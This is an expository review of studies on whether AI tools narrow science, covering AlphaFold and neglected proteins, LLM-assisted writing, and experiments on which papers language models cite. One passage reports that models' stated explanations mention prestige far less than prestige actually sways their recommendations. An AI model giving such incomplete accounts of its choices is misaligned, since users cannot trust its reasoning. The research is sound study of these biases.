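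Knowledge extent can mislead because it depends only on the paper farthest from the average position. If four papers sit at 0 on a line and a fifth sits at 10, their average position is 2 and their knowledge extent is 8. If the five are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the average is 5 and the extent is only 5, although they cover more topics. The article on roasting hazelnuts likewise increased the measured breadth of HIV research. Hao and colleagues therefore also calculated entropy, which is higher when papers are spread more evenly. Entropy was also lower for papers that used AI, so outliers alone cannot explain the result.

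The result's meaning for science as a whole is less clear, because the study compares AI-using papers with other papers, not science with AI against science without it. Papers whose abstracts mention the same family of methods would probably lie closer together in any case, and papers that mention electron microscopes might too. The other 99.25% of papers still cover the topics that AI-using papers leave out. Science becomes narrower only if AI draws scientists away from topics they would otherwise have studied.

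AI use might crowd out minority hypotheses. Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year and receive 4.84 times as many citations as those who don't, which gives others a reason to adopt it. Productive scientists may simply be quicker to adopt AI. The advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish what causes what. They also found that the use of AI on a topic had little to do with the topic's popularity, influence or funding, but seemed to depend on how much data was available. A hypothesis that nobody has collected data on could therefore lose researchers to hypotheses with large datasets, much as the NHANES papers favoured causes that the survey had measured.

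They also examined whether papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another, which they call follow-on engagement. If ten papers cite the same work, there are 45 pairs in which the later paper could cite the earlier one. If it does in nine of those pairs, engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower among papers citing work that used AI, or about seven citations instead of nine in this example. On Longino's account, objectivity requires scientists to answer their critics, and they don't do that when they ignore one another's papers.

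Yet the papers citing an AI-using paper covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than those citing other papers. Both this wider range and the low engagement between citing papers would appear if researchers in distant fields borrowed the same tool. A team diagnosing skin cancer and a team studying satellite images might cite the same image classifier but have little reason to cite each other. Their low engagement would not mean that they had neglected rival ideas.

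### What scientists read and cite with an LLM

Kusumegi and colleagues studied the use of LLMs in writing, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). To learn what LLM writing looks like, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared word frequencies in the original and rewritten versions. They counted an author as an adopter from the author's first abstract that an LLM had probably helped to write.

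Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, compared with similar authors who had not adopted. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, up to 89.3% on bioRxiv. Some of the increase may come from the way the study dates adoption, because an author in a productive period posts more abstracts, which gives the detector more chances to find LLM use. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

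Kusumegi and colleagues' evidence on reading comes from 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, Bing Chat, to its search engine, while Google's users had nothing comparable in wide use. The researchers compared the change in what Bing's users opened with the change among Google's users over the same period. Suppose, as an invented example, that books rise from 2% to 2.5% of visits from Bing and from 2% to 2.1% of visits from Google. That is a 25% increase for Bing and a 5% increase for Google. The ratio 1.25/1.05 is about 1.19, so the estimated effect of the chatbot is an increase of about 19%.

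After Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, Bing's users opened books an estimated 26.3% more often. The papers they opened were also about 0.18 years newer and had fewer citations. This evidence is useful because Microsoft, not individual scientists, decided when the chatbot would appear. But the records show only which search engine visitors used, not whether they used the chatbot or ordinary search. The launch may also have attracted curious people with different reading habits.

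Adopters' reference lists changed in the same direction. Adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books, although the difference was not statistically significant on SSRN. The works they cited were 0.379 years newer and had 2.34% less citation impact. This counts against the fear that LLMs would lead researchers to cite mainly older, highly cited work, at least for the models of 2023 and early 2024. Models choosing references on their own might behave differently, since adopters could still reject a chatbot's suggestions.

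A shift towards less-cited work could help minority hypotheses, but this shift is small, and the younger age of the references could explain some or all of it, because younger papers have had less time to collect citations. Younger references could even harm a hypothesis that the field abandoned long ago. Researchers interested in bacteria and ulcers in the 1970s needed the report from 1940, and a tool that favoured recent papers would have made them less likely to find it.

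In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed 69,209 papers in health informatics, the study of how medicine uses data and computers. Papers with signs of LLM writing covered fewer topics each and stayed closer to the centre of those topics, but they cited more references from a wider range of subjects. A chatbot that suggests extra citations for a conventional paper would produce this pattern. Feng and colleagues point out that a longer and more varied reference list may include works with little connection to the argument.

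### When good prose stops being a signal

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether complex writing still indicates good research. They scored each abstract's complexity by the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of an LLM, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference showed the same pattern.

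Publication is an imperfect measure of quality, particularly for minority hypotheses, because a sound paper counts as weak if reviewers reject it for being unfamiliar. The finding still matters for editors with too many submissions, who could once use careful writing as a rough sign of careful work. LLMs now make almost any paper read well, and Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers may rely on an author's reputation and institution instead. This would undo some of the benefit to authors who write in a second language and hurt outsiders with unpopular ideas, such as Lykoudis.

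The warning is a prediction, since the study did not measure how much weight editors gave to status before and after ChatGPT. Researchers could test it by comparing decisions at journals that hide authors' names with those at journals that show them.

### Does AI change scientists, or attract certain ones?

Suppose half the scientists in a field cite work that is nine years old on average, and the other half cite work that is eleven years old on average. If only the first half adopt LLMs and nobody's citation habits change, AI-assisted papers will still cite work that is two years newer, on average, than the work other papers cite.

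Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, found that such differences existed before chatbots. They followed 71,133 researchers who published as first author every year from 2023 to 2026. They used factors such as field, country and career stage to predict the share of each researcher's abstracts that would show signs of AI use. They then compared researchers who were below their predicted share in both 2023–2024 and 2025–2026 with those who were below it in neither period.

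| Gap between authors with fewer signs of AI than predicted and the comparison group | Before 2023 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of references | 0.75 years older | 1.59 years older |
| Number of subfields cited per paper | 0.29 fewer | 0.71 fewer |
| References the author had cited before | 3.24 percentage points more | 7.95 percentage points more |

Before 2023, authors who were later slow to show signs of AI use already cited older and narrower work than other authors, and reused the same sources more often. Nearly half of the later gap in the age of references existed by then. A study that simply compared AI-assisted papers with others would wrongly attribute that part to AI.

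Kusumegi and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this error by comparing the same authors before and after adoption. Their result would still be biased if future adopters were already moving towards newer work faster than others. Chen and colleagues' figures are also consistent with a real effect. The average age of references stayed at about 10.5 years among authors with few signs of AI, but fell from 9.75 to 9.01 years in the comparison group. AI may have caused that fall, or these authors may have moved into faster-changing subjects.

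In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) found the same mixture in the range of fields where scientists publish. They followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. The average number of fields each scientist published in rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, 15.6% above the earlier trend. Scientists whose papers showed the most AI writing had already worked in more fields before 2023, and their lead then grew. Zheng and colleagues call this "selection-plus-reinforcement", but they do not claim that LLMs caused the reinforcement.

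Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, tried to remove selection by comparing each author's work with the same author's other work in the same field. They used about two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024, and measured the breadth of references across 26 fields by entropy:

H = −Σ p × ln(p),

where p is the share of references that come from each field. A paper that takes all its references from one field scores 0. A paper that takes 90% from one field and 10% from another scores 0.33, and one that divides them equally between two fields scores 0.69.

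Writing that looked more like an LLM's was associated with broader references in every year, but the association weakened. In 2021, a rise of ten percentage points in the AI-like share of an author's text was associated with about 0.13 more entropy in the references, compared with only 0.05 more by 2024. AI-assisted papers still had broader references than other papers, but they had lost most of their earlier advantage, even as their scores on the disputed disruption index rose.

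This earlier advantage is odd, because hardly anyone was writing papers with an LLM in 2021. The AI-writing score was above zero then because some people's prose already resembled what LLMs would later produce. Yan and Ni argue that comparing authors with themselves removes any constant error in the score. But the score probably measured mostly a style of writing in 2021, perhaps one that suits papers spanning several fields, and both that style and LLM use in 2024. This change could have weakened the link even if LLMs didn't affect what anyone cited.

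### How AlphaFold moved research towards neglected proteins

Studying the use of one well-defined tool gives clearer evidence than looking for signs of AI in prose. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its genetic sequence. Finding a structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. DeepMind began releasing its predictions for free in July 2021, and a year later they covered almost every known protein.

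Scientists had already worked out some of these structures, and for those proteins the prediction added little. For the others, it was often the first structural information anyone had. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared the two groups among 546,646 proteins of scientific interest, of which only about 8% had a known structure. After the release, basic research on proteins without a known structure grew by 16% to 25% relative to the rest, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers that covered several proteins. By 2024 the difference was 35% to 40%.

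Several checks support the conclusion that AlphaFold caused the shift. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021. Papers about proteins without a known structure were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold. A smaller effect, between 7% and 17%, remained when Hill and Stein treated a protein as solved if scientists knew the structure of a fairly similar one.

For example, an AI prediction led to a new hypothesis about Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction nobody knew. A team studying fertilisation in zebrafish used AlphaFold's prediction of its structure to propose that it joins two other sperm proteins to recognise the egg. The team then tested the idea in the laboratory and found evidence for it.

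The neglected proteins still received far fewer papers, however. Before AlphaFold, proteins with known structures had received at least nine times as many on average. If a well-studied protein gets ten papers for every one on a neglected protein, a 20% rise for the neglected protein changes the ratio only to 10 to 1.2. Hill and Stein also found no matching shift in early drug research, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out, and many company tests go unpublished.

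Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found a similar change with different data. The share of newly solved structures that belonged to unfamiliar proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold2 appeared, mainly among proteins for which its predictions were reliable. Attention to understudied human genes also stopped falling in papers that used structures. Sun and colleagues estimate the gain at 29% after allowing for the earlier decline.

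They also suggest why AI narrows research in some studies and broadens it in others. In their model, a scientist picks the project with the highest expected reward, and an AI tool changes each project's chance of success. In an invented example, a familiar project is worth 1 if it succeeds, an unfamiliar one is worth 3, and both cost the same.

| | Familiar project: chance of success | Unfamiliar project: chance of success | Expected rewards | Scientist chooses |
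|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 10% | 0.50 and 0.30 | Familiar |
| Tool that helps most where data are plentiful | 75% | 11% | 0.75 and 0.33 | Familiar |
| Tool that helps most where data are scarce | 55% | 25% | 0.55 and 0.75 | Unfamiliar |

Sun and colleagues call the first kind of tool "data-reinforcing" and the second "frontier-expanding". AlphaFold is frontier-expanding because it learned from known structures but makes useful predictions about proteins unlike them. Many of the older methods that Hao and colleagues counted would be data-reinforcing, since they need a large dataset on the problem itself.

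LLMs are harder to classify. An LLM should help most with familiar questions when it repeats what many papers have covered, but it could help most with unfamiliar ones when it finds an obscure paper. The essay *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, by a former co-author of one of the *Nature* study's authors, predicts that LLMs will make the narrowing worse. It argues that scientists under pressure to publish copy whatever got past reviewers before, and that LLMs are very good at reproducing such formulas. Its example is political science, where experiments embedded in opinion surveys have become so common partly because they are a dependable way to get published.

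### Trends in the whole literature since 2022

If LLMs were already narrowing science as a whole, papers should be growing more alike. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this trend in the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They scored pairs of papers from the same year on how much their scientific terms differed, from 0 for identical use of terms to 1 for no overlap.

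The average distance hardly changed in physics or mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline had started well before chatbots, as the field concentrated on deep learning. In the health and life sciences, it seemed to fall faster after 2022. Much of the similarity came from standard passages about licences, data and authors' contributions, and when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 terms from such passages, most of the decline disappeared. Zheng and colleagues found that papers in major fields had become less concentrated in popular topics.

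These averages would barely change if a small minority disappeared, though. Suppose 1% of a field's papers defend a minority hypothesis, and the average distance is 0.90 between two mainstream papers and 0.95 between a minority paper and a mainstream one. Only about 2% of random pairs include a minority paper, so if mainstream papers replaced all the minority ones, the field's average distance would fall by about 0.001.

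In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) compared individual passages and found a clearer change. In each of eight fields, they took 300 papers a year and searched 3,000 papers from the previous five years for passages with a similar meaning. They kept these sample sizes fixed because a growing literature would otherwise produce more matches every year. The share of text with a match stayed at about 0.43% from 2015 to 2020, then rose to 1.34% in 2025. By then a quarter of papers contained at least one match, and few of these cited the paper they resembled.

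An LLM then checked which pairs of matching passages made essentially the same scientific claim. It found 155 in the six years to 2020 and 459 in the next five, including 139 in 2025. Of these studies, this one comes closest to counting ideas. But the search considered only passages that were close in meaning and shared at least six distinctive terms. If LLMs lead authors to describe an idea in the same standard words, the search will find more repetition even if authors repeat one another's ideas no more than before. The rise also began in 2021, before ChatGPT, so chatbots may have added to it but did not start it.

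### Whether any of these studies can see a hypothesis

These studies measure things that may change along with the share of a field that supports each rival explanation, but none tracks that share itself. Each could miss a hypothesis that was losing support.

| Study | What it measures | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Distance between titles and abstracts | Rival explanations written in similar terms |
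| Kusumegi and colleagues | Type, age and citation counts of works read and cited | Whether the author accepts or disputes a cited work |
| Yan and Ni | Spread of references across 26 fields | A dispute inside one field |
| Chen and colleagues | Age, variety and reuse of references | LLM use that leaves no trace in the abstract |
| Hill and Stein | Number of papers about each protein | What the papers claim about the protein |
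| Bekkerman and colleagues | Terms shared by pairs of papers | The loss of a small group of papers |
| Doron-Arad and Mossel | Passages that resemble recent work | Ideas that nobody repeats any more |

How much this matters depends on the dispute. Papers blaming ulcers on bacteria would have used different words from papers blaming acid, and cited more microbiology, so most of these measures could have detected a large shift from one to the other. The dispute that Greenberg studied, over beta amyloid in a muscle disease, would have been almost invisible, because supporters and critics used the same vocabulary to write about the same protein in the same patients. If every critical paper had vanished, the topics, fields and protein would have stayed the same. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) gets a little closer to such disputes by checking whether abstracts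 report null results, though a null result may support either side.

A direct test would repeat Greenberg's work on many disputed questions. Researchers would classify each paper by the explanation it supports, then compare each explanation's share of papers before and after 2022 in fields that adopted LLMs at different speeds. They would also have to record when new experiments appeared, to tell whether an explanation had been crowded out or refuted. LLMs could now do much of the reading if people checked how well they recognised papers supporting the less popular explanation.

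## Experiments on which papers language models cite

The reference list of a finished paper combines its author's choices with those of any tool the author used. To study the tool alone, researchers give a language model a set of papers, or a text with a citation missing, and record what it cites. In an early experiment of this kind, Algaba and colleagues (2025) had models suggest references. According to the summary in *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026), the models strongly favoured papers that were already highly cited and came from prestigious journals and conferences.

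That preference for highly cited papers may arise because the papers are famous, because they are more relevant than the alternatives, or because they appear more often in the models' training data. Three experiments from August and September 2026 separate some of these causes.

### Choosing papers with their status hidden

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, so none was obscure or famous. The researchers kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors' surnames, assigned random publication years, and left out journals and citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then each wrote 120 short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, the model saw 30 randomly drawn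 papers and could cite at most ten.

As a baseline, a computer picked the same number of papers from the same panels at random. The twelve most-cited papers, a tenth of the total, received 15.6% of these random citations. Their share is above 10% because some papers appear in more panels than others or are picked more often by chance. When the models chose, the most-cited tenth received between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the citations.

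Each model also left between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers uncited, although each paper appeared in about 30 panels. If a model treated all the papers alike, a given paper would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of never being cited. Each model must therefore have repeatedly passed over the same papers.

The models' choices depended mainly on what the abstracts were about. When the researchers gave each title and abstract a different surname, year and place in the list, GPT-5 mini's preferences followed the text. They barely changed when other models had reworded the abstracts. Content accounted for about 90% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, and the invented surnames and years accounted for another 5%, mostly because of the surnames.

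The models tended to favour papers about the core technique, such as "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features", over papers that applied it to a particular problem, such as detecting objects in 3D. Alemohammad and colleagues found this pattern after the fact, using keywords they chose, and the pattern explains less than a third of the variation. They also can't tell where the preference came from. The models may have learned from their training data which papers people cite and recognised those papers by their meaning, or they may all favour text that reads like a citable paper.

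These results show how a hypothesis could drop out of syntheses even if its papers were as easy to find as any others. If those papers seemed peripheral to the field, a model with room for ten references would tend to omit them every time. The results don't show a model rejecting a minority hypothesis, because the 120 papers aren't sorted into rival explanations.

### Whether experts would choose the same papers

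To test whether the models were simply picking the most relevant papers, Alemohammad and colleagues gave 53 of the 120 panels to eight researchers who knew the subject. The experts' top tenth of papers received 18.9% of their citations, against 18.7% expected if they had chosen at random. The baseline is higher here because chance has a larger effect with fewer panels. On the same panels, each model's top tenth received between 24.5% and 31.9% of its citations. The experts had only selected papers, while the models had also written a text, so the team had the models repeat the task without writing. Their top tenth still received between 22.9% and 34.5%.

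The weakness of this comparison is that one person completed 41 of the 53 panels. The other seven people completed only 12 between them, too few to say much about anyone else. If all eight had contributed equally, each could have had strong favourites that cancelled out in the total, but the main participant's choices were just as even when analysed separately, at 19.6% against a baseline of 19.9%.

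The experts' choices on half of the panels also didn't predict their choices on the other half. The experts may have had no fixed favourites, or they may have chosen in a hurry. Every task gave the same broad topic, which all 120 papers fitted, so a careful reader had little reason to prefer one paper over another. The researchers roughly estimate that the experts could have had a shared preference up to 7.5% as strong as the average model's without the test detecting it.

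The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the models' preference goes beyond obvious relevance, but weak evidence about how scientists in general choose papers. It also provides no evidence about how people cite when they can see a paper's authors and citation count. Chu and Evans's records show that human citations are highly concentrated under those conditions.

### Mixing models from different companies

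Alemohammad and colleagues found that models from different companies largely favour the same papers. On a scale where 1 means identical preferences and 0 means unrelated ones, models from different companies scored 0.63 to 0.70 on average, and models from the same company 0.77 to 0.83. A field whose members used several companies' models would therefore cite a narrower range of papers than it would if the models' preferences differed.

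The models also agreed on individual papers more often than they would have by chance. Each time a paper appeared in a panel, all eleven models could cite it. In 2.5% of cases all eleven did, and in 19% none did. If each model had independently cited a random third of the papers, those figures would have been about 0.0005% and 1%.

To measure what mixing models could achieve, the researchers counted how many papers two reference lists had in common. Two random lists of ten papers from a pool of 120 share 0.83 on average. Overlap above that is excess overlap, which is mathematically equivalent to the excess concentration of citations.

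| Who chooses | Papers shared by two lists, on average | Excess left, compared with the average model |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent choice | 0.83 | 0% |
| The average model alone | 1.33 | 100% |
| All eleven models equally | 1.19 | 72% |
| The least concentrated model alone | 1.13 | 60% |
| The best possible mixture | 1.10 | 55% |

Mixing models cancels only the preferences they don't share. If one model cites a paper too often and another too rarely, the mixture treats it about fairly, but mixing doesn't help a paper that none of the eleven cites. The best mixture combines only the three models whose choices were least concentrated. Using the least concentrated model alone does nearly as well, so most of the mixture's advantage comes from avoiding the worst models. A university that bought subscriptions from three companies to protect diversity would therefore get little for its money, at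 least with these models and this task.

### Twelve rounds of machine-written papers

The next part of the experiment more closely resembles the repeated copying that an abandoned hypothesis depends on. Alemohammad and colleagues added the 120 papers that each model had written to its pool, drew new panels of 30 from the larger pool, and had the model write 120 more. They ran eleven of these rounds after the first, until each pool held 1,440 papers, of which only one in twelve was real. Eight models took part, but not the Claude models, because they kept exceeding the limit of ten citations.

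When a real paper appeared in a panel, its chance of being cited rose from 33% in the first round to 63% in the last, and to 92% for one model. But real papers appeared so rarely that their share of all citations fell from 100% to less than a sixth. This was still nearly twice their share of the pool, so the models partly made up for the dilution.

When machine-written papers replace some of the real ones, a model can cite each remaining real paper more often even if its preferences haven't changed. Suppose a review cites one paper from a panel of four, and the model is twice as likely to choose a given real paper as a given machine-written one. If all four papers are real, each has a 25% chance of being cited. If only one is real, its chance rises to 2/5, or 40%, because the model is less likely to choose each of the other three. But the real papers' combined share of citations falls from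 100% to 40%.

The researchers checked this explanation by comparing panels within the same round, some of which happened to contain more real papers than others. In all eight models, a given real paper was 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points less likely to be cited for each additional real paper in its panel, although in two models the difference could be due to chance. But competition doesn't explain the whole rise. In the second round, when half the pool was real, models cited real and machine-written papers about equally often. Later batches of machine-written papers did worse than the first, which also made the real papers more attractive by comparison.

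The correlation between models' preferences was much lower for machine-written papers (0.20) than for real ones (0.68). Each model still preferred some machine-written papers over others, but mostly not the same ones as the other models. The shared preference therefore applied mainly to the human literature, where the original evidence for minority hypotheses would be.

Being cited never made a paper more likely to appear in a later panel, so the experiment omits the feedback created by search engines that rank papers by citations. With that feedback, a paper that models did not cite in the first round would also become harder to find in the second.

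### Criticism that turns into support

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, looked at why a text cites a paper as well as which paper it cites. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing and removed about 64,000 sentences that cited earlier work, one at a time. Each time, they gave a model the surrounding sentences, the paper's title and the section heading, and asked it to write a replacement sentence citing the same number of real papers. The conference papers came out after the training data of all six models ended, so the models could not have memorised the missing sentences.

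A separate LLM sorted the original human sentences and the models' replacements into three groups. Supporting citations back up the author's claim or approach, contrasting citations dispute the cited work or set the author's own work against it, and the rest mention the cited work as background. In the human sentences, 21% of citations were supporting and 19% were contrasting. In the models' sentences, the contrasting share was lower, between 10.7% and 17.2% depending on the model. Five of the six models wrote a larger share of supporting citations than people did, up to 41% for GPT-5.1.

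In one example, the human authors had cited a study to argue that language models lack a working version of "theory of mind", the ability to infer what others think and want. GPT-5.1 filled the same gap with a sentence saying that language models can develop this ability, and cited a different paper in support. Its text left out the critical study without misreporting it, much as critical results were left out of the beta amyloid papers that Greenberg studied.

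When the human sentence was contrasting, the models wrote a contrasting one in only 35% to 51% of cases and a supporting one in 12.5% to 31%. They made the opposite change, from supporting to contrasting, in 4% to 8% of cases.

A model that sees two neighbouring sentences can't always tell that the author meant to disagree, so it will sometimes guess wrong. But people wrote supporting and contrasting citations about equally often, so unbiased guesses should be wrong in both directions at similar rates. More context did not help in a test on 600 gaps where a third of the human sentences were contrasting. GPT-5.1 wrote contrasting sentences about 10% of the time, whether it saw only the neighbouring sentences or the full paragraph and the paper's abstract. However, even an abstract may not reveal which earlier studies an author rejects. Nobody told the models which side to take in this experiment,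 and they might well write criticism if an author asked for it.

The result also depends on an LLM judging sentences that other LLMs wrote. To check the LLM's judgments, Liu and colleagues had three people label a small sample of human sentences and GPT-5.1's replacements. By majority vote, the share of contrasting sentences fell from 26% to 18%, and the share of supporting sentences rose from 37% to 55%. The LLM judge's labels showed a larger fall in contrasting sentences, from 35% to 19%, so it may exaggerate the change.

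### Older, better-known papers by more distant authors

When human authors disagree with earlier work, they tend to cite newer and less well-known papers than when they support it. The papers they cited in contrasting sentences averaged 322 citations and were 2.25 years old, compared with 583 citations and 2.93 years in supporting sentences. Debate over minority hypotheses would often appear in these contrasting sentences, since a new claim has to be argued with before it is widely known.

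The models chose older papers than people did, especially in contrasting sentences, where the difference was 1.6 to 3.3 years. Part of this difference must arise because the models' training data can't include the newest work. But when Liu and colleagues counted only cited papers from before 2024, which all the models could have known, the age difference was still larger for contrasting sentences than for the others. According to He's summary, Algaba and colleagues found that models favoured newer papers, so a preference for old work may depend on the models or the task.

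Popularity follows a different pattern from age. The results of *Citing Less Critically* show that the models' preference for popular papers was strongest in supporting sentences, although the abstract describes this preference, too, as stronger in contrasting ones. In supporting sentences, the models' choices had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the human authors' choices. The difference was much smaller in contrasting sentences, where two models chose papers with fewer citations than the human authors' choices. A model is therefore most likely to pick a famous paper when it cites support for a claim. For a minority hypothesis, this means that the accepted view gets extra endorsements, while critics of that view are more likely to go unmentioned than to be replaced by more famous critics.

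In another respect, the models cited more widely than people did. Human authors cited themselves or a direct co-author in 7% to 10% of cases, most often to support a claim. The models cited the same people in fewer than 2% of cases. They also tended to cite authors who were more distant in the co-authorship network. That could help scientists who hold an unpopular view and have few well-placed colleagues. However, the researchers could trace a connection for only about a quarter of human citations and an even smaller share of the models', and authors with few publications are the hardest to trace.

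All these comparisons cover only references that the researchers could match to a database. The share matched ranged from 40% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 82% for DeepSeek-V3.2. In a check of 100 unmatched titles from each of two models, 28% of GPT-5.1's and 73% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's referred to papers that don't exist. The results of the comparisons held when the researchers used only the gaps where every model had at least one matched reference.

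### When only the prestige changes

Alemohammad and colleagues hid the signs of status, but the AI tools that scientists use to find papers often show them to the model. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested what difference this makes. They wrote 250 research questions in computer science and asked a model to recommend the best of ten papers for each. The model saw each paper's title, abstract, venue and citation count, along with its authors' institutions and h-indices. An author has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.

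They then changed the prestige data but left the titles and abstracts alone. In one version, they swapped the data of high-prestige and low-prestige papers. For a question about analysing product reviews, for example, they swapped the details of a paper with 767 citations from a leading conference and one with 60 citations from a little-known outlet. In another version, they gave papers of middling prestige higher citation counts and h-indices, and more prestigious institutions and venues.

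Across eight models, 39.2% of recommendations changed when the data were swapped. The rate ranged from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for a small version of Llama 3.1, and the three leading commercial models in the study had the lowest rates. When the data were inflated, 21.7% of recommendations changed.

The direction of the changes is less clear than these totals suggest. With inflated data, 68.2% of the changes went to a higher-prestige paper, but with swapped data only 40.9% did, which is surprising if models favor prestige. One reason may be that the models had mostly recommended high-prestige papers to begin with, which left more room to move down than up. The models also ran on their default settings, which add some randomness, so some recommendations would probably have changed even with identical data.

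A better test is to look at which papers gained and which lost, because random changes should not consistently favour one group. The table sorts papers by their true prestige.

| | High prestige | Middling prestige | Low prestige | Recent papers (2024–2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of candidates | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of recommendations, real data | 52.1% | 20.8% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
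| Share of recommendations, swapped data | 32.5% | 29.0% | 20.2% | 18.3% |
| Share of recommendations, inflated data | 49.1% | 22.8% | 12.0% | 16.1% |

With real data, high-prestige papers received far more recommendations than their share of the candidates. They lost nearly all of that advantage when their data were swapped with those of low-prestige papers and their abstracts were left unchanged, which is strong evidence that the models were responding to prestige. Inflation had a much weaker effect. Middling papers gained only two percentage points, so many of the changes must have cancelled one another out. A journal or sponsor that inflated a paper's credentials would therefore have gained little from these models on average, though the effect varied between models.

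In a preliminary test on three small models, Jinadu and colleagues attached different prestige data to ten copies of the same abstract. The journal or conference mattered most, followed by the authors' h-indices, and their institutions hardly mattered. Other researchers have reported that models favor prestige when reviewing manuscripts. A minority hypothesis that can't get into leading journals would be at a disadvantage in this kind of search, even if the model were given its abstract.

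### Telling a model to ignore prestige

Jinadu and colleagues also tested two instructions meant to reduce the bias. The milder one told the model not to consider fame, institutions, h-indices or citation counts. The stronger one added venues to the list and told the model to judge only by the abstract.

| Instruction | Recommendations that changed when prestige was swapped | Explanations that mentioned prestige |
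|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The mild instruction's overall effect was small enough to be due to chance. It reduced the changes in most of the small models but increased them by 2 to 5 percentage points in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Any one of these three increases could be due to chance, but the combined increase probably isn't. The mild instruction didn't mention venues, the strongest signal in the preliminary test, which may partly explain its small effect. The strong instruction helped all eight models but had almost no effect on how they responded to inflated prestige.

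The last column shows that checking a model by reading its explanations can be misleading. Under the strong instruction, mentions of prestige fell by three-quarters, but the effect of prestige on recommendations fell by less than a third. A user would read favorable comments about a paper's method and see no sign that the conference's name had influenced the choice.

He found similar limits in an earlier experiment that changed only the apparent gender of authors. GPT-4o selected papers with male names more often than the same papers with female names when the list was unbalanced, and instructions reduced the bias only modestly. When most of the papers in a longer list had male names, three of the four models picked those papers more often than their share of the list would predict. When most had female names, the effect was weak or absent, so the evidence for a general bias towards the majority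 is limited. If models did favour the more common explanation, publishing more papers on one side of a dispute would give that side more than its proportional share of citations. Researchers could test this by varying how many papers in a list support each side.

### Why authors' reference lists look different

In real papers, Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted LLMs cited slightly newer and less-cited work. This conflicts with the experiments, partly because the baselines differ. Alemohammad and colleagues compared models with random choice, and a reference list can be narrower than a random one but still broader than the author's usual one. But this can't explain the results of Liu and colleagues, who compared models with human authors and still found that the models favored popular papers.

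The age of the models probably doesn't explain the conflicting findings either. Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, before most of the models in these experiments existed, so both findings could be right if newer models were more likely to cite famous papers. In the experiment with hidden status, stronger models did tend to concentrate their citations more, with several exceptions. But the stronger models that Jinadu and colleagues tested were less influenced by prestige, and the models that favoured popular papers in the masked-citation task included two from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5.

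Live search is a more plausible explanation. Microsoft's Bing chatbot could search the web, while Liu and colleagues made models cite from memory in their main test, and the other two experiments supplied the papers. A model is most likely to remember papers that many texts mention, but a search can find one that hardly anybody has cited. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search, its share of contrasting citations stayed at about 10%. They reported only the tone of the citations in this test, not the popularity of the cited papers, so search may lead models to less famous work without increasing the share of contrasting citations.

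The limit on citations also matters. In trial runs without a limit, the models in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers they saw, and their choices were no more concentrated than random ones. An author with no strict page limit can accept nearly everything a chatbot suggests. If a paper has 30 references averaging 500 citations each and the author adds ten averaging 300, the average falls to 450, even though the author has removed none of the original references. Accepting more suggestions would also explain the longer reference lists that Feng and colleagues found.

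Finally, authors decide what stays in the paper. Many of the LLM users that Kusumegi and colleagues identified may have had a chatbot improve their English without letting it choose any references. The size of the effects supports this. If a model had chosen one reference in ten, and its choices had three times as many citations as the author's would have had, the list's average would have risen by about 20%, but Kusumegi and colleagues measured a fall of about 2%.

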